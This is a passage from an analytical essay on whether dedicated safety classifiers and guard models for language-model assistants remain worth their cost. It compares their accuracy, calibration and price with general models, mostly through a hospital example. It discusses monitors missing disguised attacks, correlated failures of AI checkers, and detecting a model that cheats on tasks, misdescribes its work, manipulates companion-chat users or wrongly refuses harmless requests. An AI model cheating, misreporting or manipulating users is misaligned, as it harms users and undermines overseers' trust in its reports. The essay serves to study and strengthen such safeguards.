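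The researchers tested two of these guardrails on real queries from the bank and compared them with GPT-5.2, a far larger model that had only a written description of the rule. They scored each by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to safe and unsafe queries. On attempts to manipulate a financial search engine, the small model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73. On questions outside a help chatbot's subject, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. The second result is weaker than it looks because the small model classified only 76% of those queries correctly, while a filter that let everything through would have been right on 77%, since 154 of the 200 were harmless. The tests were also small and internal, and another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, so GPT-5.2 might have scored higher with instructions from a careful engineer.

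The main objection to the argument from control is that the hospital can instead put its policy in the main model's prompt, change it whenever it likes and give the pharmacists a different version. Developers keep making models better at following instructions, so this option improves every year without any work by the hospital. Changing the prompt can also be quicker than changing a classifier. A new classifier threshold takes effect at once, but a new policy may require new training examples. Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, so if it changes the list in any important way, it presumably has to generate more data and retrain them.

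Defenders reply, first, that engineers can adjust a classifier's strictness more predictably than a prompt's. An engineer who adds "be a little more careful about patient records" to a prompt must test the model to learn how many more harmful requests it now refuses and how many more innocent callers it turns away. With a classifier, the engineer can score a fixed set of labelled requests once and calculate how many harmful requests it would miss and how many innocent ones it would block at every possible threshold. Second, a longer prompt can affect the model's other work, as it did in Claude Code. A page of warnings about patient records might make the assistant hesitant about booking appointments, whereas a classifier leaves the model's ordinary answers alone unless it blocks them.

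These replies support a separate check, but they don't show that the check must be a small, specially trained model. A second call to the general-purpose model would also work if the hospital asked it for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The hospital could then adjust the threshold and rewrite the policy without affecting the assistant that talks to callers. A small classifier is preferable only if it is more accurate or costs less.

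### Cost, delay and falling prices

Anthropic has published unusually concrete figures on how much computing its safeguards use. The first version of its classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. The classifier that reads question and answer together needed 50% more than that, so Anthropic put a linear probe in front of it. The probe screens all traffic, using activations that Claude has already computed, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computing. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but it also pays for the computing, so it has a strong reason to measure that accurately.

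The same design would help the hospital. If the large model checked only the 376 requests that the small classifier flags, the two together would cost $2.50 a month, compared with $40 for a second call on every request. The large model could also clear many of the 196 requests that were flagged wrongly. A first stage can tolerate many more false alarms if it sends flagged requests on for a second check instead of blocking them.

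But a saving of $38 a month is only as durable as the price of the large model, and the price of a given level of capability has been falling fast. How fast is in dispute. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, chose fixed scores on six benchmarks and followed the price per token (a word or part of a word) of models that reached them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs instead, so their figures allow for newer models that use more tokens to reach an answer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, estimates how long token prices take to halve among cheap and mid-priced models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds an index from 21,024 list prices and adjusts it for the capability of the models on sale. If the hospital's $40 bill fell at each of these rates, a year later it would be:

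| Estimate | Price falls in a year by a factor of | The $40 bill after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest and fastest cases | 9 to 900 | $4.44 to $0.04 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, typical range | 5 to 10 | $8 to $4 |
| Du, cheap models | 1.9 | $21 |
| Zhu | 1.7 | $24 |
| Du, mid-priced models | 1.6 | $26 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. Epoch AI's data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and the institute doubted that the steepest falls would last. Zhu covers January 2025 to July 2026 and finds no fall in the last six months. Prices also fell at very different rates depending on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching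 the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

The studies also measure different prices. Epoch AI and Gundlach's team track what a buyer pays by always switching to the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard, while Zhu tracks the whole range of list prices. Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 10% a year to one of about 59%. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, while what the hospital pays is closer to the price per completed task. Zhu can't establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price per task, but cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate a thirteenfold fall each year since 2023. Zhu had the necessary data for only a few of the models in Emberson and Roodman's study and says the index can't be used to test their result.

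The studies that follow a fixed standard look more relevant to the hospital, because it needs a checker that is good enough, regardless of how capable the average model is. On those figures, the cost argument will hold for only a few more years at the hospital's scale. However, the hospital would have to keep changing models to benefit. Zhu finds that the list price of an existing model falls by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price. Each time the hospital switches models, someone has to measure the checker's error rates again and choose a new threshold.

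The standard a checker must meet may also rise. If attackers get better models too, last year's checker may no longer be good enough, and the hospital may need something close to the newest model, which costs more each year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that if demand keeps outrunning the supply of computing power, access to the best models will keep getting more expensive, while small, cheap models will continue to match the current best quickly.

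Optimists about prices have the stronger argument when the task stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will be a lasting burden, because companies pay it every time a model is used, whereas they can spread the cost of training over many uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly that the burden may not last. A request that a large model can judge correctly today will probably cost very little to judge in three years.

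A second model call may take just as long even if its price falls by 90%. A probe avoids most of this delay by reusing computation the main model already does.

### What a safeguard is worth per request

Whether these merits justify keeping a particular classifier depends on how much harm it prevents and how much trouble it causes. For each request, on average:

net value = h·m·(1 − q)·L − (1 − h)·f·K − c

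| Symbol | Meaning | Hospital's figure |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of requests that are harmful | 2% |
| m | Share of harmful requests on which the model fails | 5% |
| q | Share of those failures that the classifier also misses | 40% |
| L | Loss from each failure | $500 |
| f | Share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocks | 2% |
| K | Cost of each wrong block | $2 |
| c | Cost of running the classifier on one request | $0.0001 |

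The first term is the earlier formula for damage prevented, applied to a single request. The second is the loss from turning away innocent callers, and the third is the running cost. The error argument is about q.

With these figures, the classifier prevents 30 cents of damage per request and costs a little under 4 cents, almost all of it from wrong blocks. Now suppose the hospital installs a better model that fails one tenth as often. The benefit falls tenfold, but the other two terms stay the same, and the classifier starts to lose money. If the better model can also do ten times as much damage when it fails, perhaps because the hospital now lets it change prescriptions, the original value returns:

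| | m | L | Damage prevented | Wrong blocks | Running cost | Net value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 5% | $500 | 30.00¢ | 3.92¢ | 0.01¢ | 26.07¢ |
| Better model, same duties | 0.5% | $500 | 3.00¢ | 3.92¢ | 0.01¢ | −0.93¢ |
| Better model, riskier duties | 0.5% | $5,000 | 30.00¢ | 3.92¢ | 0.01¢ | 26.07¢ |

The hospital can respond to the loss in the middle row by raising the classifier's threshold instead of removing the classifier. The higher threshold from the earlier example reduces wrong blocks from 2% of harmless requests to 0.5%. Suppose it also makes the classifier miss 60% of the model's failures instead of 40%. The damage prevented falls to 2 cents, but the cost of wrong blocks falls to 0.98 cents, so the classifier is worth about 1 cent per request again. Because the safeguard is controlled separately, its owner can make it less intrusive as the main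 model improves, instead of having to either keep it unchanged or delete it.

The argument about prices matters little in this example. A second call to the large model costs 0.39 cents more per request than the small classifier, but wrong blocks cost ten times that per request. If the large model reduced wrong blocks from 2% to 1.8% of harmless requests and was otherwise just as good, it would pay for itself. Price matters more for a free chat service with a billion requests a day, because the computing bill is enormous and an unnecessary refusal costs the company very little.

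The tenfold rise in L, the loss per failure, is an assumption. More capable models can do more damage, and companies give them more responsibility, but L may not grow as fast as the failure rate falls. The middle row still applies to a hospital that upgrades to a better model but continues to use it only to book appointments.

It is also likely that q will fall below 40%, because the requests that still fool a better model may well fool the classifier too. How much this matters depends on the loss per failure. With the original threshold, the classifier would have to catch 79% of the better model's failures to break even at a loss of $500 per failure, but only 8% at $5,000.

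## The view that components last by being rebuilt from general models

Between 2023 and 2025 Meta released four generations of its guard model, Llama Guard. It fine-tuned each one from a newer version of Llama, its general-purpose model, as Wu, Chen and colleagues record in *TRACE* (2026). Meta replaced the guard model three times, but the model's job stayed the same. People who hold a third position in the dispute expect most components to follow this pattern. They agree with Cherny that hand-built parts soon go out of date, and with the defenders of safeguards that something still has to do the checking. So they advise engineers to keep rebuilding components from general-purpose models.

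### Four degrees of separateness

Rebuilt components vary in how separate they are from the main model. At one extreme, a component has its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its own training, as Silero VAD does. Developers also make such models by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's answers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) distills Llama Guard 3 into a smaller classifier, because guard models with 1 to 9 billion weights need a graphics processor to answer quickly. A hospital could run the distilled classifier on an ordinary server, but would probably have to retrain it to add a category.

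A fine-tuned copy of a general-purpose model, such as Llama Guard, is less separate from the main model because it has learned from much of the same text. It also costs more to run. It reads the list of forbidden categories along with each request, so engineers can change the list without retraining it.

A component can also read the main model's own activations or output probabilities, as Anthropic's probe does. This takes almost no extra compute, but engineers have to refit or at least retest the component when they change the main model, and it can only detect differences that appear in those activations or probabilities.

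Finally, developers can train the behaviour into the main model, as they do with refusals and as OpenAI did with turn-taking in GPT-Live. They then have no separate component to run, but they also can't adjust the behaviour separately or rely on another component to catch the model's mistakes.

| Form of the component | Cost per check | Independence of the main model | How its owner changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
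| Own weights and training | Very low if small | Highest | New threshold, or retraining |
| Fine-tuned copy of a general model | Moderate | Partial | New threshold or policy text |
| Reading of the main model | Almost nothing | Low | New threshold, and refitting for a new main model |
| Behaviour trained into the main model | Nothing | None | Retraining the main model |

Building a component closer to the main model can also give it more information. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains an observer that shares the assistant's weights to answer questions about what the assistant did, and rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour. Two outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse. The extra information matters most for detecting whether a model has cheated on a task or misdescribed its work, and less for detecting a caller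 who is trying to extract patient records, since most of that evidence is in the caller's own words.

### Do guard models improve with their base models?

If components made from general-purpose models inherit their progress, a guard model should improve when its developers start from a better base model. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four other models produced in response. In all five guard model families that came in more than one size, the larger version scored higher on requests, reasoning and answers, though sometimes by very little. On requests, PolyGuard's largest version scored 8 points higher than its smallest, compared with 3 points for Qwen3Guard and 0.03 for YuFeng-XGuard.

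An earlier comparison of ten guard models points the other way. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used 1,445 prompts, including ordinary conversation, known attacks and some new ones. In the two families that he tested in two sizes, the smaller version won. Wu's team tested the same four models and ranked both pairs the opposite way. (F1 combines precision and recall in one score.)

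| Guard model | F1 on requests, Wu and colleagues | Accuracy, Young | Harmful prompts caught, Young | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights | 48.4% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 73.1% | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 49.4% | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 60.5% | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |

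For Llama Guard, the last two columns explain much of the disagreement. The small version flags far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Since 65% of Young's prompts were harmful, a guard that flags freely does well on them. At the hospital, where 2% of requests are harmful, the small version would catch 115 of the 200 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 3,500 harmless ones. The large version would catch only 44 but wrongly flag about 265, making it 96% accurate, compared with 64% for the small one. Young's figures don't show which version would perform better if their thresholds were set to produce the same number of false alarms.

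That explanation doesn't work for ShieldGemma, because its two sizes raise false alarms at nearly the same rate. The instructions given to the guard may matter more here. When Young tried seven wordings on the small ShieldGemma, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, far more than the 7.7-point difference between the two sizes. The ShieldGemma models also wrongly flagged a great deal of safe content in the TRACE test but let most harmful prompts through in Young's. The two tests used different prompts, but such a large reversal suggests that the set-up also affected the result.

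Both findings can therefore be true. A larger base model usually makes a better detector possible, but the threshold, the wording and the kind of attack can easily outweigh that advantage. In TRACE, for example, the smallest PolyGuard beat the largest at judging both reasoning and answers on requests that attackers had disguised.

How developers fine-tune a base model can matter as much as which base they choose. NVIDIA and Meta both built guards from Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA's scored 86.0% on requests in the TRACE test, 13 points above Meta's larger Llama Guard 3. The smallest YuFeng-XGuard, with 0.6 billion weights, matched a Qwen3Guard nearly seven times its size, although both come from the same family of base models. A newer base also does not guarantee a better guard. The four generations of Llama Guard scored 39.9%, 70.5%, 73.1% and 66.5%, so the latest did worse than the one before.

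Developers' own tests are similarly mixed. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a strong correlation between model size and performance, especially against manipulation and across languages. In *UniGuard* (2026), replacing a base model of 0.6 billion weights with one of 4 or 8 billion brought only marginal gains, and the paper treats the structure of the training data as more important. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) likewise ranks its smallest model above several guards of 4 billion weights. The model in *GLiGuard* (2026) has only 0.3 billion weights, but it came within 1.7 points of the best average score on requests and answered up to 16.6 times faster than the guards it was compared with.

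The TRACE result deserves somewhat more weight than Young's on the question of size because it covers more families. But F1 can overstate the quality of a guard that flags too many requests. Since 57% of the requests were harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 73%. Three large general-purpose models also voted on most of the labels, so each guard's score depended partly on agreeing with them, and larger guards may simply agree with large models more often. On this evidence, the hospital can expect a guard built from a better model to be better on average, but it should test each new version on its own requests before replacing the old one.

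### A safety signal in the main model's first word

One recent method does not need a separate guard. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, found that the probabilities for the first token of an answer differ between harmful and harmless requests, even among unlikely tokens. Their detector, LADE, uses this difference.

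To build it, they ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, on one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. For each token they calculated:

gap = |average probability after harmful requests − average probability after harmless requests|

LADE uses the 500 tokens with the largest gaps. When a new request arrives, it takes the main model's probabilities for these tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. It then computes the average distance from the resulting list of numbers to the five nearest lists from known harmful requests. If that distance is below a threshold, LADE blocks the request before the model writes anything.

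Lee's team compared LADE with three guard models, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model to protect:

| Detector | Average accuracy | Time per request | Memory, including the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 96.9% | 34 ms | 15.0 GiB |
| WildGuard, 7 billion weights | 94.7% | 553 ms | 28.5 GiB |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 85.2% | 86 ms | 37.3 GiB |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 57.5% | 15 ms | 15.5 GiB |

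WildGuard was still better at catching undisguised harmful requests, but LADE did better against disguised ones. The token list also worked with other models. Accuracy averaged 96.6% across all 36 pairings of six models, in which one supplied the list and one used it. A hospital that changed its main model could keep the list, but would have to convert the list to the new model's tokens and run the stored harmful requests through that model once.

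LADE depends on the main model's safety training. It classified 68.4% of requests correctly on Google's Gemma-7B before that training, 94.0% on the trained version, and 96.5% on a later Gemma. LADE can therefore improve when the main model does, without anyone rebuilding it. However, Lee's team tested only fairly small open models, and a hospital that rents a closed one would need the vendor to supply the probabilities. The threshold also suits some models less well than others. On Mistral-7B, adding LADE raised the number of wrongly refused everyday instructions from 10 to 82 out of 500.

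### A harness trained into the model

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) go further and train a harness's lessons into the main model. They first had an AI coding agent develop a specialised harness for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given compound. Each harness contained tools, written advice, stored experience and code that intercepted bad actions.

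The model they wanted to improve, Qwen3.5-9B, then worked in a minimal harness that had a single tool, the command line. Before each action ran, GPT-5.6 Sol checked it against guidance from the specialised harness and either passed it or made the smallest correction needed. Ye's team fine-tuned Qwen on these corrected records. Then they removed both the reviewer and the specialised harness and tested the model on new tasks:

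| Share of tasks completed | Minimal harness, before training | Specialised harness, before training | Minimal harness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model also processed 27–86% less text per task, because it no longer needed the specialised harness's long instructions. Its 2.6-point lead over the specialised harness could be chance, since it comes from single runs on 256 scored items, but the 21-point gain over the untrained model is too large to be chance. These results come from a separate fine-tuned model for each of the three kinds of work. A single model trained on all three averaged 35.8%, so one general-purpose model kept only part of the gain.

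The specialised harness improved the finished system, even though that system ran without it. In the chemistry tests, training Qwen on GPT-5.6 Sol's unaided work left its score at 12%. When the reviewer had the correct answers but no guidance from the harness, the score rose only to 15%. With the guidance, it reached 30%. Qwen apparently learned a way of working from the harness that it did not learn from the stronger model's examples.

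Some of the harness's value did not transfer to the trained model. The chemistry harness also supplied specialist knowledge and code that checked whether proposed molecules were valid, which may explain why it kept its lead there. Learned behaviour is also less dependable than code that runs every time. Ye's team identified 28 behaviours that Qwen had shown only with the specialised harness attached, and the trained model reproduced them 82.3% of the time on average. For example, one piece of code kept the agent from repeating calls that had already failed, and the trained model avoided these repeats on 22 of 31 tasks. That may be reliable enough for saving time on spreadsheets, but it would not be for enforcing a rule about who may open a patient's record.

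### What to build by hand

In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*, Omar Khattab discussed where engineers' work will last if the parts keep changing. Khattab develops DSPy, a framework for programming with language models. He thinks Sutton's essay is about maximising intelligence, whereas people write software to get reliable, controllable systems. He points out that the world already has eight billion general intelligences and still needs software. In his view, making a system reliable means "subtracting agency and subtracting intelligence in exactly the right places".

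Khattab compares the essay's warning to the old programming advice against premature optimisation. His example is obscure code that calculates a square root by manipulating the bits of one particular machine. On a different machine it may be slow or wrong, while a program that calls a square-root function will keep working. He sees the same mistake in most prompts. They mix the definition of the task with phrases that happened to work on an earlier model, so nobody can later tell which is which.

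He thinks engineers should put their effort into a plain description of the task, tests of what counts as success, and code for the tools and the flow of information. They should be able to swap the model, the reasoning strategy and the training method without changing any of these. At the hospital, this means keeping the written policy on patient records, a collection of labelled requests, and the code that decides what happens after a block, while treating the guard model as replaceable. The labelled requests would let the hospital notice if a new guard did worse than its predecessor, as Llama Guard 4 did in the TRACE test.

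Khattab has a stake in this advice because DSPy is built around the same separation, and he says his safest bets could turn out wrong. But he supports it with some history, arguing that after each major change in AI methods, the best systems have again contained specialised modules. He shows the design of a question-answering system from 2006, whose separate parts for analysing the question and searching different collections look much like a present-day team of agents. The resemblance suggests that this division of labour can persist when the technology changes, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

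Atharva Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, gives complementary advice for the parts that won't last. When a model isn't yet good enough at a task, he suggests building whatever makes the product work today, but making it especially easy to remove. For instance, early coding assistants split a project into chunks, indexed them and gave the model the ones most likely to be relevant. Newer ones just give the model a search tool. A team that had kept its indexing behind a single interface could have switched without rewriting its product.

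Raykar would still keep retries, reliable execution and good interfaces, which better training won't supply. He also accepts a permanent hand-built design for tasks that need neither a long series of actions nor deep thought, and his first example is classification within a pipeline. Many safety classifiers fit that description when requests are straightforward. A cleverly disguised request may need more thought, so the exemption applies less clearly to classifiers that face determined attackers.

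### Shared blind spots

The main objection to rebuilding components from general models is that a rebuilt component may make the same mistakes as the main model, which would make it less useful as a second check. LADE is the clearest example because it detects a pattern that safety training left in the main model, and a kind of harm that the training never covered may produce no such pattern.

Lee tested LADE on the safety-trained Gemma-7B. Under one automated method of disguising requests, the model gave harmful answers to 42 of 50 requests without any defence and to 41 with LADE. Under four other methods, LADE reduced the total number of harmful answers from 195 to 38. The shared weakness appeared under only one method, so an average over all five would hide it.

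Using a different base model for the component may reduce the overlap, but Kim and colleagues found similar errors in models from different companies, which suggests that some overlap would remain. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) adds that having several models judge the same document is little better than having one judge it.

A more capable base model may not improve a checker that hasn't been told what to look for. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models missed most of the available evidence of a simple kind of error, and the more capable ones showed no detectable advantage. A hand-written 20-line check did as well as any checker could. Adding one sentence that told the models what to compare raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

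## Can a general model do the safety classifier's job as well?

The hospital can replace its safety classifier with a second call to its large language model only if that call judges requests about as well. In direct comparisons, general-purpose models mostly beat dedicated safety classifiers, known as guard models, on material unlike the guards' training data, but they lose, sometimes badly, to guards trained on examples of the task being tested.

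### Identical items

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general models and four guards the same items from public safety tests. There were seven tests, with about 200 items from each:

- BeaverTails: questions paired with harmful or harmless answers
- XSTest: harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and dangerous ones that resemble them
- Ethics: descriptions of moral and immoral acts
- WildGuard: requests that include disguised attacks
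- Aegis: requests sorted by a detailed list of harms
- ToxiChat: offensive and inoffensive dialogue
- ToxiGen: statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using a slur

About half the items in each test were harmful, so a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. Hu left Ethics out of the comparison with guards, because their makers didn't build them to judge everyday morality. On the other six tests, the averages were:

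| Checker | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis, 7 billion | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

Every safety classifier tested raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. Two of them also missed fewer harmful items, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed far more. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it failed to flag most of the harmful items in BeaverTails.

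The average for the general models is misleading, though, because they failed in opposite directions. Across all seven tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Without Llama, the general models' average false-alarm rate on the six shared tests drops from 33% to about 23%. The best general model, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged 20% of the harmless items in those six tests and missed 9% of the harmful ones. It did better overall than three of the guards and only slightly worse than WildGuard, whose training data overlapped with one of the tests.

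Some of the general models' errors came from the prompt. Llama flagged 97% of the harmless items in XSTest, but only 33% after Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Testing a model with one prompt is therefore a poor way to judge what it can do.

The larger limitation is that Hu's ranked models are small and about two years old. Hu also ran gpt-5.4-mini outside the ranking, and it had 9.7% false alarms and 19.4% misses over all seven tests. To audit the labels, Hu had two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items without seeing the official answers. Their agreement with those answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (which discounts agreement by chance), was 0.89 and 0.87. On a sample that is half harmful, that means they matched about 95% and 93% of the official answers. WildGuard was right about 88% of the time in the guard comparison. The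 two samples differ and 150 items is not many, but I would be surprised if a frontier model didn't top the table above.

The ranking also changes with the cost of each kind of error, which Hu scores per request as:

cost = (1 − h) × false-alarm rate + h × λ × miss rate

Here h is again the share of harmful requests, 2% at the hospital, and λ is the number of false alarms that cost as much as one miss. If a miss cost no more than a false alarm, ShieldGemma would be the best of the four guards even though it misses half of the harmful requests, and using no guard would cost even less. With the hospital's earlier figures, $500 for a failure and $2 for a wrong block, λ is 250. Qwen2.5-32B and WildGuard then cost nearly the same, and ShieldGemma costs about four times as much as either.

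### How far to trust the stated confidence

A checker is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Hu sorted each model's answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share correct|)

The general models' average error was 0.205, which means their confidence was off by about 20 percentage points. All six were overconfident. If the hospital blocked only requests that such a model called harmful with 95% confidence, far more than one in 20 of the blocked requests would be harmless.

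Engineers can easily correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant fitted to labelled examples. For Gemma-2-9B the constant was 6.2, which turns a confidence of 99.9% into one of about 75%. The model's calibration error fell from 0.169 to 0.037. After this correction, five of the six general models had lower calibration errors than any uncorrected guard. The same method could correct the guards, so the hospital has little reason to prefer either kind for its calibration.

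But the correction needs the model's probabilities, and vendors often hide them. Hu couldn't get them for gpt-5.4-mini, and *UniGuard* reports none for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hospital could instead prompt such a model to give its confidence as a number. In Hu's tests, confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the raw probabilities for all six models. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it allows only ten thresholds.

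Temperature scaling can't improve that separation, because it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence. That ranking matters if hospital staff review the doubtful cases by hand. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the rest. The same procedure lowered OLMo-2-7B's error rate only from 32.2% to 24.7%, so staff would review half the cases themselves and the model would still misjudge about a quarter of the others.

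Guards can also lose their calibration when the input changes form. Every existing guard tested in *UniGuard* had a calibration error above 0.30 on at least one kind of input that it hadn't trained on. *UniGuard* rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms, including a plain request, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. It then trained a small guard on all the versions together, with a penalty for confidence that exceeded the guard's average success across them. The guard's calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of input was between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 when it was trained without the penalty, although its verdicts were about as accurate either way.

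### Material the guard hasn't seen

The same experiments show how narrow a guard's skill can be. They cover three tests: records of agents' actions, violations of a written policy, and policies that users define for themselves. The scores are F1:

| Checker | Agent records | Policy violations | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion, for agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
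| PolicyGuard, 4 billion, for policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion, for user-defined policies | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

AgentDoG and PolicyGuard scored highest on the tests they were built for, but PolicyGuard scored 7% on agent records, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, which is now several releases old and was not trained as a guard, ranked first or second on every test and had the highest average.

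For a company whose assistant only answers questions, this may not matter. If the hospital gives its assistant new tools every few months, the guard will keep receiving inputs in forms it wasn't trained on, and a general model is the safer choice. UniGuard's results weaken that argument somewhat. Training on several forms of the same cases brought a model with 0.6 billion weights close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary requests and answers. But UniGuard's developers had anticipated agent records, and they make no claim about new kinds of harm or new tools.

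Hand-written rules are narrower still. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested checks on agents' actions, such as shell commands and database queries. On a set made up mainly of attacks that look like normal work, rules were right 48.1% of the time, while four general-purpose judges from two providers scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud computing, which raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but didn't help in the categories where harmful and harmless actions look the same. For example, an engineer and a thief can fetch a password with the same command, so a rule that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer.

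Rules did much better when an action's wording showed the danger. On a separate set of 630 actions, they were right 95.4% of the time by themselves. When Yang added a general judge that could overrule them only if it was confident enough, accuracy rose to 98.3% and misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, without increasing false alarms. An earlier version, in which the judge ruled on every action, was less accurate and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. The hospital can't learn from these results how a general judge compares with a trained guard, because Yang compared the judges with rules. The results do support Sutton's view of components that consist entirely of human knowledge.

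### Labelled examples

Guards do best when their developers have examples of the exact problem. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) studied chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, which can harm users by manipulating, controlling or belittling them. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, and ten language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, took turns as the companion. Claude Sonnet 5 then identified the companion's first harmful reply in each dialogue. The dialogue up to and including that reply became a harmful example, and the same dialogue cut off one reply earlier became a safe one.

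Liao's team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of these examples and called the result CompanionGuard. They tested it on another 857, alongside recent general models and existing guards that received the same list of harms. The two error rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1. The last column averages F1 over the 13 kinds of harm and the safe class, so it shows how well each checker could name the harm:

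| Checker | Accuracy | Safe replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Naming the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73% | 6% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 44% | 18% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4% | 36% | 29% | 51.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 59.6% | 19% | 54% | 37.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 46.7% | 3% | 84% | 20.2% |
| CompanionGuard, 8 billion | 73.5% | 27% | 26% | 68.3% |

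The general models easily beat the existing guards. Both existing guards in the table were less accurate than simply flagging every reply, which would have been right 61.6% of the time. CompanionGuard, which is Llama Guard 3 with extra training, matched the best general model on accuracy and beat every general model at identifying the type of harm.

Much of the difference between rows comes from each checker's threshold for flagging. GPT-5.6 Luna flags nearly everything, while Llama Guard flags almost nothing. A hospital that could adjust GPT-5.6 Luna's threshold might get a more useful balance between false alarms and missed cases, so its 73% false-alarm rate isn't a fair measure of how well it can tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. The safe examples are also unusually difficult, because each comes from a dialogue that was about to go wrong. All the false-alarm rates should be much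 lower on ordinary chat.

The labels are also somewhat suspect. Claude Sonnet 5 produced them, but when it was tested against them, it agreed only 72% of the time. In the test, it had to judge the latest reply against all 13 categories, whereas for labelling it had read the whole dialogue and looked for one particular kind of misbehaviour. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. Some of CompanionGuard's advantage may therefore come from learning patterns specific to Sonnet 5's labelling, which wouldn't help the users of a real product.

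The general models did far worse in an experiment in *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026). An agent tries out an unfamiliar tool three times and then proposes a final action. In one case of each matched pair, the tool behaves plausibly in the trials but will do harm if the final action combines certain settings. For example, a search tool might be dangerous only when the agent exports results with cross-checking turned off. The checker sees the trial runs and the proposed action and must accept or reject the action.

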